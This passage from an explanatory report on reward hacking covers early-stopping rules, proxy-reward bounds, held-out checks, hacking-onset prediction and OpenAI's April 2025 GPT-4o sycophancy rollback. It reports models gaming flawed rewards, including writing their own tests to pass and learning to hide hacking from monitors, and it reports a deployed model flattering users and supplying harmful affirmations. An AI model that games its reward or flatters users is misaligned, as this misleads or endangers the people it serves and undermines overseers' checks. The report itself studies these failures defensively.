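To measure how often each case arises, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, including grids, trees and processes with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They increased optimisation in small steps, using each of two training methods for half the runs. One method gradually lowered a bonus for random behaviour, and the other chose actions at random but increasingly favoured those with the highest expected proxy reward. The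 true reward fell after its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to future rewards. This rate depends on the mixture of artificial tasks, so it isn't an estimate for real ones.

The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it was expensive. This is the true reward lost under one of the two training methods, and the other gave nearly the same results:

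| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The average loss over all the runs is about 26%, including those in which stopping early helped. Among runs with a fall, a fitted line suggests that the rule broke even only when the fall was about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, although the fit is loose. These results use the actual angle between the two rewards. A trainer with a looser limit on that angle would stop sooner and lose more.

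### The Mario objection

When Karwowski and colleagues presented the paper online, one reader guessed that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. Suppose an agent plays the video game Mario and the proxy rewards moving right. After a little training, Mario moves right more often than he would if the agent pressed buttons at random, so he also falls into the first pit more often. If the true reward were for falling into pits, it would rise at first, then drop once Mario learned to jump. According to the objection, training would therefore have to stop before he clears the first obstacle to rule out any possible drop in true reward.

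The reply was that a limit on the angle excludes strongly opposed rewards such as this one. That is correct, and the objection as stated ignores the limit. But the cone of possible rewards may still include some that give most of their weight to progress and a little to pits. The outcome then depends on how steeply the proxy is still rising when Mario learns to jump. With a limit of 10°, training continues until the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below 17% of its maximum possible value. With a limit of 30° the cut-off is 50%, and with 60° it is 87%.

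How soon training reaches these cut-offs depends on the task. If the cleaning robot had many equally common rooms, with proxy weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule would give up 3% of the available proxy gain at 10°, 13% at 30° and 28% at 60°. Mario is a harder case because his early actions decide which later states he can reach. A random policy almost never gets past the first pit, so its occupancy beyond the pit is close to zero and it starts near many faces of the polytope. Training can reach those faces before Mario's behaviour has changed much. The experiments fit this explanation, since the average loss was 10% with random transitions and 44% on grids with a cliff, where the agent has to complete a long series of moves.

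Calling the rule useless is therefore too strong, but the objection is right about the kind of task people usually want reinforcement learning for. The rule makes sense where any fall in true reward would be very harmful and a smaller gain is acceptable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, that an imperfect proxy can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a trainer also needs to know where the safe limit is, and for this stopping rule that depends on θ.

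### Where a limit on the angle could come from

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data and the learning method, or from expensive measurements of the true reward. In a small problem, a trainer could make random changes to the policy, spread evenly over all directions in the polytope, and measure how each affects the proxy and the true reward. The correlation between the two effects estimates the cosine of the angle. If 100 changes gave a correlation of 0.6, the best estimate of the angle would be 53°, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 61°.

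This can't work for a chatbot. Each possible text is a separate action, nearly all are gibberish, and the angle weights them all equally. No sample of practical size would reveal much about the few texts that matter.

A small angle is also a strong requirement. *STARC* (2023) studies a family of distances that includes this angle and proves that they bound worst-case *regret*, the true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward, from above and below. A small angle is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Anyone who could prove that the angle was small would already know that full optimisation was fairly safe and would have little need to stop early. At the other extreme, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all reward functions are roughly at right angles to one another.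 When θ = 90°, the rule stops at the first face.

Low error on the training data doesn't limit the angle either. Suppose the robot's proxy was trained on data from a policy that mops half the time in the kitchen and vacuums on only 1% of hall steps. The proxy is wrong by 2 about vacuuming and right about everything else. Vacuuming makes up 0.5% of the data, so the mean squared error is 0.005 × 4 = 0.02, and the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.987. The angle is still 53°. If vacuuming were a hundred times rarer in the data, the error would be a hundred times smaller and the angle would be the same. New test data from the same policy would not help, since vacuuming would be just as rare in it.

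A learned reward can predict comparisons accurately and still produce a poor policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models trained on about 52,000 comparisons predicted new comparisons almost as well as those in the training set, but policies trained on these models did far worse on the true reward than policies trained on it directly. Even some reward models with over 99% test accuracy produced poor policies. The learned rewards consistently scored the poor policies above the good ones, so the problem was not a failure of optimisation.

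Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a way to use the rule when the initial angle isn't small. Whenever the stopping condition is met, the trainer collects more information, fits a better proxy with a smaller θ, and continues. They prove that this ends at the best policy for the true reward if the limits on the angle shrink to zero. The procedure resembles refreshing a reward model during training, with the rule determining when to refresh it. But every new proxy needs its own valid limit, and the procedure doesn't provide a way to find one.

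### Using a correlation instead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with something easier to measure. They use the correlation r between proxy and true reward on the states and actions that a *base policy* visits, such as the policy before optimisation. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. χ² measures how far the new occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It penalises actions that the base policy rarely took, and does so much more heavily than KL divergence. If the new policy does anything the base policy never did, the guarantee no longer applies.

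Let the robot start from the policy that produced its training data, with r = 0.987, and follow the proxy uphill:

| Policy | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|
| First face (1, 0.26) | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Corner (1, 1) | 0.006 | 0.006 |

A trainer who stopped where the guarantee was highest would stop at the first face, which is again the right place. Continuing for as long as the guarantee stayed positive would be much worse, because the robot could lose almost everything it had gained.

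The weak point is the measurement of r. In a sample of 200 steps from the base policy, the robot has a 37% chance of never vacuuming. The measured correlation would then be 1, the penalty would be zero, and the formula would appear to guarantee the whole proxy gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their idea as a training penalty rather than a stopping rule. In all five of their environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty made the true reward worse. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps so highway traffic moved freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With a χ² penalty on the occupancy measure, it rose to −1,150 instead. In the language model experiment, the gold score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without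 a penalty and rose to 16.9 with one. The penalised results use the best of several penalty strengths, chosen by true reward, which a trainer would not normally have.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Their penalty is weighted by √(1 − r²)/r. If r is the cosine of an angle θ, this weight equals tan θ, the factor in a worst-case training objective that Karwowski and colleagues derived alongside their stopping rule. The new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's, though Liu and colleagues calculated the worst case using the value of r they had trained with. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each environment and kept the one with the best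 worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for controlling blood glucose.

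## Held-out checks during language model training

Karwowski's stopping rule needs a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can differ, and nobody knows how to find one for a chatbot. The commonest rule in practice is to measure quality during the run instead:

1. Save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters, at regular intervals.
2. Score each checkpoint on something the optimiser does not train on.
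3. Stop when the score has fallen k times in a row.
4. Go back to the checkpoint with the highest score.

Suppose the scores are 60, 64, 63, 66, 65 and 61, and k = 2. The run continues after the drop to 63 because the next score is higher. It ends after two drops in a row, to 65 and then 61, and the trainer keeps the checkpoint that scored 66.

If checkpoints are saved, as the designs were in the toy problem, training for too long wastes little except computation, while stopping too early loses any gains from further training. A trainer with computation to spare should therefore continue when in doubt, as long as the check can identify the best checkpoint afterwards.

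### Choosing the check

Fresh human labels are usually the closest available measure of the true objective, but they are slow to collect and noisy. If people compare a checkpoint's answers with the starting model's, they need about 400 comparisons to tell a 55% win rate from an even split, and the trainer has to repeat this for each checkpoint. People also sometimes prefer answers that merely look good.

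A second reward model can score thousands of answers with little compute, so its average score has little sampling noise. But it may share the proxy's errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it should have different pretraining and different preference data.

Exact verification compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program against hidden tests. It takes little effort and little judgement, but it works only for some tasks and measures only part of a response's quality. For example, a model's final answers to maths problems can stay correct while its explanations get worse.

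A trainer could combine these checks by scoring every checkpoint with a second reward model, then paying people to compare the few checkpoints around the apparent peak. The checks don't help if a company overrules them at release, as in the case described in the next section.

### Keeping the check out of the reward

Even a good check can stop working if the trainer adds it to the reward. Suppose the proxy overrates long answers, and a second reward model overrates confident answers but penalises padding. If only the proxy is in the reward, the second model's score falls as the answers fill with padding, which alerts the trainer to the problem. If both models are in the reward, the policy also learns to sound confident, and the second model's score can then rise whether or not the answers improve.

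The same problem arises with monitors that look for *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), citing Baker and colleagues, warns that a model trained against such a monitor may learn to hide its hacking.

Exact verification is a partial exception. If a verifier has no errors to exploit, adding it to the reward improves the reward, and the trainer can still use it to check performance on new questions. A learned judge that has been added to the reward can't be reused this way, even on new questions, because the policy has learned to exploit the judge's errors, so the trainer needs a different judge for the check.

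### Two declines in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the consecutive-decline rule in a scheduler, the program that divides a cluster's processors among many customers' training jobs. The paper's version of the rule, also called EvalStop, ends a reinforcement learning job after two consecutive declines, saves its best checkpoint and frees its processors.

Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop entirely in simulation. They generated the jobs, the training curves and the labels for which runs were hacking, and trained no language models. They ran the simulation with five random seeds, using 200 jobs each time, about 80% of which used reinforcement learning. In 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then dropped. In the other 40% it rose throughout, apart from noise. EvalStop received a score after every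 15% of a run but did not receive the labels.

They compared EvalStop with a rule that stops every reinforcement learning job 65% of the way through, and with one that stops a job when its training loss, the quantity the training algorithm minimises, levels off:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
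| Fixed stop at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were hacking, and recall is the share of hacking jobs that the rule stopped. The false-positive rate is the share of non-hacking jobs that the rule stopped. This rate seems to count jobs that didn't use reinforcement learning and so could never hack. The fixed rule stops every healthy reinforcement learning job, so its false-positive rate among those jobs must be 100%, not 64.5%. EvalStop's rate among the same jobs is about 2.3%.

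The simulator's design made these results likely. Only hacking runs decline, so a rule that looks for declines should separate them well from healthy runs. The loss levels off at about the same time in both kinds of run, so a rule based on loss could not separate them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of curve are idealised and say that the main missing test is to replay EvalStop on records of real training. They don't report the quality of the checkpoints EvalStop saved, which would matter most to the customers.

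With k = 1, EvalStop stopped 127 jobs although only about 92 were hacking, so over a quarter were false alarms. With k = 3 it stopped 57, so it missed more than a third of the hacking runs. With k = 4 it stopped only two, probably because a run that peaks 60% of the way through training, with a check every 15%, has only two or three scores left. A larger k therefore requires more frequent checks.

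Checking every 5% of the run raised the computation saved to 24.1%, while checking every 30% lowered it to 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues don't give false-positive rates for this comparison. I expect more frequent checks to raise them, because quality changes less between checks while the noise in each score stays the same.

Noise alone can easily produce two consecutive declines. If quality is flat and the errors are independent, all six orderings of three successive scores are equally likely, so the chance of two declines in a row is one in six. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of this happening at least once is 77%. Requiring three consecutive declines reduces it to 23%. Stopping on a false alarm does little harm if quality would have stayed flat, but noise can also trigger a stop while the model is still slowly improving.

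Noise also hides real declines, because a single lucky score resets the count. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise to 0.05, recall fell to 88.9% and precision to 91.3%. At 0.12, recall was 69.6% and precision was 81.1%. A check with 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.05 if the score is the share answered correctly and about half the answers are right.

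### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a hand-written formula and not a learned model. It rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and took no account of whether the answer was right. But the questions had known answers, so they could measure true quality exactly. They held back 84 questions and scored three early checkpoints from a run of 476 steps:

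| Step | Proxy reward | Held-out accuracy | Correct out of 84 | Logged KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 42 | 0.00093 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 37 | 0.00198 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 28 | 0.00725 |

A rule with k = 2 would have ended the run at step 45 and returned to step 15. That would have been the right decision, because by the end of training, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072.

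At step 30, though, a trainer had almost no evidence of a problem. When half the answers are right, a score on 84 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 84), or about 5.5 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7.7 points if their errors are independent. The first drop was 6 points, less than one standard error. The total drop by step 45 was 16.7 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence. The size of the fall was more informative than the number of declines, so a stopping rule should take it into account.

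A larger check would have given a useful result sooner. Detecting a real 6-point drop four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, takes about 860 questions per checkpoint if the errors are independent. But both checkpoints answer the same questions, and the comparison depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up 20% of the set, a set of about 340 questions is enough. A trainer should therefore compare checkpoints question by question. Sahoo and Shenk did so for the full run and found that 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

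The accuracy fell mainly because the model stopped giving an answer. The instructions asked for "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" at the end of each response, with a limit of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The proxy's scores kept rising with length past that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, and the share with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy among those that did answer was 65.7%, compared with 55.6% before training, but this is based on only about 35 responses. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or was reaching the token limit before it could answer.

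An exact check revealed this failure without anyone having to anticipate it. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length. A trainer who read a few responses at step 45 could have made both changes and restarted training instead of just stopping.

They also designed a score to detect this kind of failure by measuring how lawyerly a response looked. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. It rose from 0.890 to 0.937 over the three checkpoints and ended close to its maximum of 1 for nearly every response, right or wrong. Keeping a check out of the reward is therefore not enough if the reward already favours what the check measures.

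The logged KL divergences are tiny compared with the budgets of several nats in Gao's experiments, but the figures may not measure the same thing. Sahoo and Shenk took theirs from the training batch at each step, and don't explain how they estimated them or whether they are averages per token or totals per response. Pinsker's inequality provides a rough test: the probability of any event can differ by at most √(K/2) between two policies K nats apart. If 0.00725 nats were the total for a whole response, accuracy could have moved at most 6 points. It seems to have fallen by about 17, although with 84 questions some of that could be noise. An average per token fits better. For responses of 136 tokens, it would put the policy about 1 nat from its starting point, so 0.007 nats from this run is not a sound divergence budget.

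### How a check wears out

A held-out score becomes less trustworthy as the trainer makes more choices with it. Suppose a run produces 50 equally good checkpoints, and the errors in their scores are independent. Because of the winner's curse, the highest score will be about 2.25 standard errors above the checkpoint's true quality. On Sahoo and Shenk's 84 questions, a model that is right half the time would appear to be right 62% of the time. In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints tend to get the same questions right. A trainer can correct it by scoring the chosen checkpoint once more on questions kept for that purpose.

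The distortion can be worse when the trainer uses the scores to decide what to build next. Statisticians call the study of this problem *adaptive data analysis*. Imagine 50 models that answer the 84 questions by tossing a coin. The trainer keeps the answers of every model that scored above half, reverses the answers of every model that scored below half, and takes a majority vote. The vote will be right on about 73% of these questions but only 50% of new ones. The trainer has used the same 50 scores as before, but the inflation has risen from 12 points to 23.

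Someone who tries many changes to a training recipe and combines all those that raised the held-out score can end up with an inflated score. When the candidates don't depend on earlier scores, the inflation grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. When earlier scores guide the choices, as they do in combining the successful changes, it can grow with the square root of the number itself. The trainer may then need ten times as many held-out questions to make ten times as many choices without increasing the inflation.

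A single run with a two-decline rule does little to make the held-out questions less reliable, since the trainer uses the scores only to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. The questions become less reliable as many runs reuse them. Replacing them from time to time helps, as does showing the people who design the runs only whether a new model beats the old one by more than the noise.

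### A signal from inside the reward model

All these checks need new judgements or known answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signal that needs neither during the run. It uses the reward model's internal representation of the policy's responses to check whether they still resemble the starting model's.

An ordinary reward model may pick up features that have little to do with preference, such as length. Miao and colleagues train theirs, InfoRM, to compress each response into a short list, usually of 128 or 256 numbers, and to calculate the reward from that list alone. They penalise information in the list that doesn't help predict which response people prefer.

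They run the starting model's responses through InfoRM and record the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which captures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new response with list s is its *Mahalanobis distance*:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

This distance measures how unusual a response is, given the normal variation. Suppose two numbers describe each response, and they vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A response that differs from the average by 5 on just the first number is at a distance of 5, while one that differs by 5 on just the second is at a distance of 0.5.

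If the starting model's lists follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. Miao and colleagues flag a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting model's responses would be at least as distant. Their signal is the share of the policy's responses that they flag, which should be near 1% at the start of training.

The tests used four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked, because they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off the subject, were consistently outliers. The share of outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply when the policy over-optimised an ordinary reward model. Simpler measures of distance separated hacked responses from the others much less well. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably match hacked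 responses.

Miao and colleagues then used the signal for early stopping with one model, Llama 2 7B, on two sets of prompts. Stopping a run against an ordinary reward model this way gave much better responses, as judged by GPT-4, than training to the end. It also did better than a KL penalty. But they don't state what share of outliers triggered the stop, and a trainer would need true scores from earlier runs to choose that threshold.

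The signal refines the divergence budget. It ignores changes that don't affect InfoRM's representation, such as a new opening word unrelated to preference, whereas a budget in nats counts them. But it still measures difference rather than quality, so a response much better than any the starting model could produce might also be an outlier. And if a mistake doesn't make a response an outlier in InfoRM's representation, the signal won't detect it. GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and judged the results, so the two kinds of evidence are less independent than they look.

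In other experiments, Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the same distance from the reward. This improved the results further, according to GPT-4. The share of outliers stayed low, but it was no longer an independent check because the model was now being trained to keep that distance small.

### Predicting the onset before a run

Deng and colleagues found that the point at which hacking begins varies widely between runs, even when the training recipe stays the same. An earlier run is therefore not a reliable guide to when a trainer should concentrate the checks.

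Deng and colleagues trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems, and built loopholes into the reward. In one version, the model could write its own tests and earn full reward by passing them. In another, it could earn full reward by memorising the examples in the question. They used hidden tests to identify the correct programs, so they could label every response as correct, hacking or neither. They define the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. They recorded 325 runs with 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 hours of processor time.

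For eight recipes on the larger model, they ran training ten times with different random seeds. They then repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The error averaged 23.5%:

| Recipe | Error of five real runs | Error of SimHack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts most prone to hacking last | 44.5% | 18.1% |
| 32 responses per prompt | 40.3% | 19.3% |
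| Random order, second seed | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Prompts most prone to hacking first | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| 64 responses per prompt | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| Random order, first seed | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| Easiest prompts first | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row probably mean that most of these runs never reached the onset, since Deng and colleagues count such a run as reaching it on the final step. Excluding that row's recipe, the average error of five real runs is 26.9%. A single earlier run would presumably be a worse guide, so it is unsafe to stop at the step where the last run went wrong, even if the recipe is identical.

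SimHack, their prediction method, simulates how training would change the model's behaviour, without training it. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or neither, with starting values estimated by sampling from the untrained policy. At each simulated step, it draws some responses and uses their rewards to update the probabilities, including those for other prompts, since a model that learns a trick on one problem may use it on others. It estimates the size of these effects from a few real training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets of hacking.

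Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe, and used it to predict the onset for the eight recipes on the larger model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for predictions from five real runs. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time, less than three runs of the larger model, and a trainer can reuse them to compare many recipes.

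Half the runs begin to hack before the median step, however, so the median is not the best guide to when to start checking. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would have begun to hack, and scored these predictions with a measure that penalises guessing too late more than guessing too early. SimHack's average loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs, so SimHack had almost no advantage.

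SimHack was more useful for choosing a training recipe. Deng and colleagues used it to pick four new prompt orders, which delayed the onset of hacking in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler orders. Starting with the easiest prompts, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many alternatives. Sampling more responses per prompt also led to an earlier onset, perhaps because it gives the model more chances to find the loophole. A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner.

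These results come from deliberate loopholes that the researchers could detect, and the new recipes drew on the same pool of prompts as the runs used for fitting. SimHack can't predict a kind of hacking that nobody has yet labelled. By the onset, half of the responses are already hacks, and the best checkpoint may have come much earlier. A trainer should start frequent checks well before the predicted step and use the measured scores to decide when to stop.

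## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had generally done well in tests before release. Some of OpenAI's testers felt something was off, but the company gave more weight to a trial in which users liked the new model. User approval had also been one of the training signals, so the trial shared that signal's bias.

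Most of what is known about the cause comes from two OpenAI posts. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed, and Willison compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

### Small changes that add up

To train a ChatGPT update, OpenAI first fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The signals reflect, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

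The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on responses. Reinforcement learning has to score responses that no user has seen, so this signal was presumably a model trained on past votes, though OpenAI doesn't say so. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

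An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let s be a model's agreeableness, from 0 for blunt to 1 for fawning. Suppose the primary signal is s − s², which is also the model's true quality, while user approval is simply s. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the total reward is

(1 − w)(s − s²) + ws = s − (1 − w)s²

For w up to a half, this is highest at s = 1/(2(1 − w)). Now suppose that each of three changes moves a sixth of the weight from the primary signal to approval:

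| Changes made | Weight on approval | Agreeableness | True quality | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One | 1/6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Two | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

One change alone raises approval by a fifth and lowers true quality by only 4%, a drop that a test could easily miss. All three together destroy the model's quality, and the loss is about eight times the sum of the three separate losses. So it is important to test the combination as well as the parts. OpenAI did test the combined model, but in this example the worst model would score highest on a test based on approval.

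Stopping early could have helped here. If training starts from a blunt model at s = 0 with half the weight on approval, true quality peaks at s = 0.5, partway through the run. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives scores for successive checkpoints, so it is unclear whether any of them was better than the model it released.

### Which checks were independent

OpenAI reviewed the finished model in four ways. Expert testers talked to the model and judged it partly against the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

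| Check | What it measured | Did it share the bias towards approval? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Unlikely for maths and coding, unclear for the rest | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help given to malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide | Probably not | Not given separately |
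| Expert testers | Behaviour in conversation | Not directly | Some felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Votes, side-by-side preferences and usage | Yes | Users liked it |

The A/B test used new responses and new votes, so it could have revealed a reward model that was bad at predicting votes, but not a difference between what people vote for and what is good for them. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Usage figures may have a similar bias, since people may spend more time with a chatbot that flatters them.

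This case differs from Gao's experiments, in which the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. The trial suggests that the gain in approval was real. The mistake was to treat approval as the true objective. This illustrates leogao's point that people reward answers that merely look good. Refreshing the reward model with new votes would not have fixed the problem, because the new votes would have had the same bias.

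A larger trial wouldn't have fixed it either. Suppose an update's worse answers lower the share of thumbs-up votes by 2 percentage points, but its flattery raises it by 5, so approval rises by 3 points. With 1,000 votes for each version, about half of them favourable, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the result is inconclusive. With 10,000 votes for each, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the company can be almost certain that approval has risen. It will therefore be more confident in releasing a worse model.

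Users also vote too soon for their votes to reflect a response's later effects. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit their job on impulse, they may give the response a thumbs-up and only later regret quitting. OpenAI said in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Why no test measured sycophancy

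OpenAI had discussed the risk of GPT-4o being sycophantic for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But it had not turned any of this work into a test that an update had to pass before release.

The existing tests were unlikely to catch the problem by accident. A maths question has the same answer whoever asks it, so a good score says little about whether the model tells people what they want to hear. The safety tests mostly measured whether the model would help people who wanted to do harm, but the April update could do harm when the user was sincere, by validating doubts, fuelling anger or encouraging impulsive decisions.

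To measure sycophancy, a tester has to change the user's opinion while keeping the facts the same. For example, they could describe a quarrel between two flatmates from each side in turn, and count how often the model tells both that they are right. Someone has to decide in advance that this behaviour matters and what level of it is unacceptable.

OpenAI also says that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often over the previous year, but that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A set of test questions can therefore become less useful as people start asking about other things, even if nobody trains on the set.

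A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. If a model gave seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including a single case. A full release would affect about 5,000 people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the trial did include a case, it might count the harmful response as a success because the user gave it a thumbs-up.

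### Good numbers and a vague warning

Before release, OpenAI had one warning from a check that didn't depend on users' votes. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. A bad result on a safety evaluation could block a release, but OpenAI had no rule for how much unease among testers should block one.

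OpenAI says it was choosing between releasing the update and withholding it based only on these subjective doubts. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

We can't judge from this one case how much weight the testers' doubts deserved, because the company doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 30% of good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 23% chance of a serious flaw, up from 10%. A successful A/B test should lower that figure only if flawed updates are less likely than good ones to succeed in the test, so it gives no reassurance when the suspected flaw is something users enjoy.

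A 23% chance of a serious flaw is enough to justify more testing, though it may not be enough to abandon an update. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what bothered them, looked for a pattern, and written a test for it. The previous version of GPT-4o was still available, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Returning to an earlier checkpoint was the right response, but OpenAI did it only after releasing the new one to the public.

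### Changes to the release process

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgements, even when an A/B test looked good. This addresses the main failure because it lets the independent check stop a release. The commitment does not specify how strong the testers' doubts must be.

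Some of the other changes keep part of the old bias. In its first post, OpenAI said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people later regret, but someone could be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees with them. In the second post, OpenAI proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before release. Volunteers probably like ChatGPT more than most people do, but they can explain in words what is wrong, which is more informative than a thumbs-down.

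OpenAI will also have to keep the new sycophancy tests out of the reward, or a model could learn to disagree with users only in the situations the tests cover.

### What outsiders could establish

People outside OpenAI could see how the model behaved. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Examples like this are good evidence that the model could give dangerous responses, but they don't show how often it did so or how much worse it was than the previous version.

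OpenAI is the only source for the explanation of the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes the incident from public reports but does not test the model. OpenAI's two posts give no weights for the reward signals and no figures from the A/B test. They also don't report the most useful experiment, which would be to train the same update without the thumbs-up signal and see whether the sycophancy disappeared. OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part".

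OpenAI's account of its decision to release the update is more convincing than its account of what went wrong with the model. A company has little reason to invent an admission that it released a model despite its own testers' doubts. But even an honest company can be wrong about which of several simultaneous changes made a model worse.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

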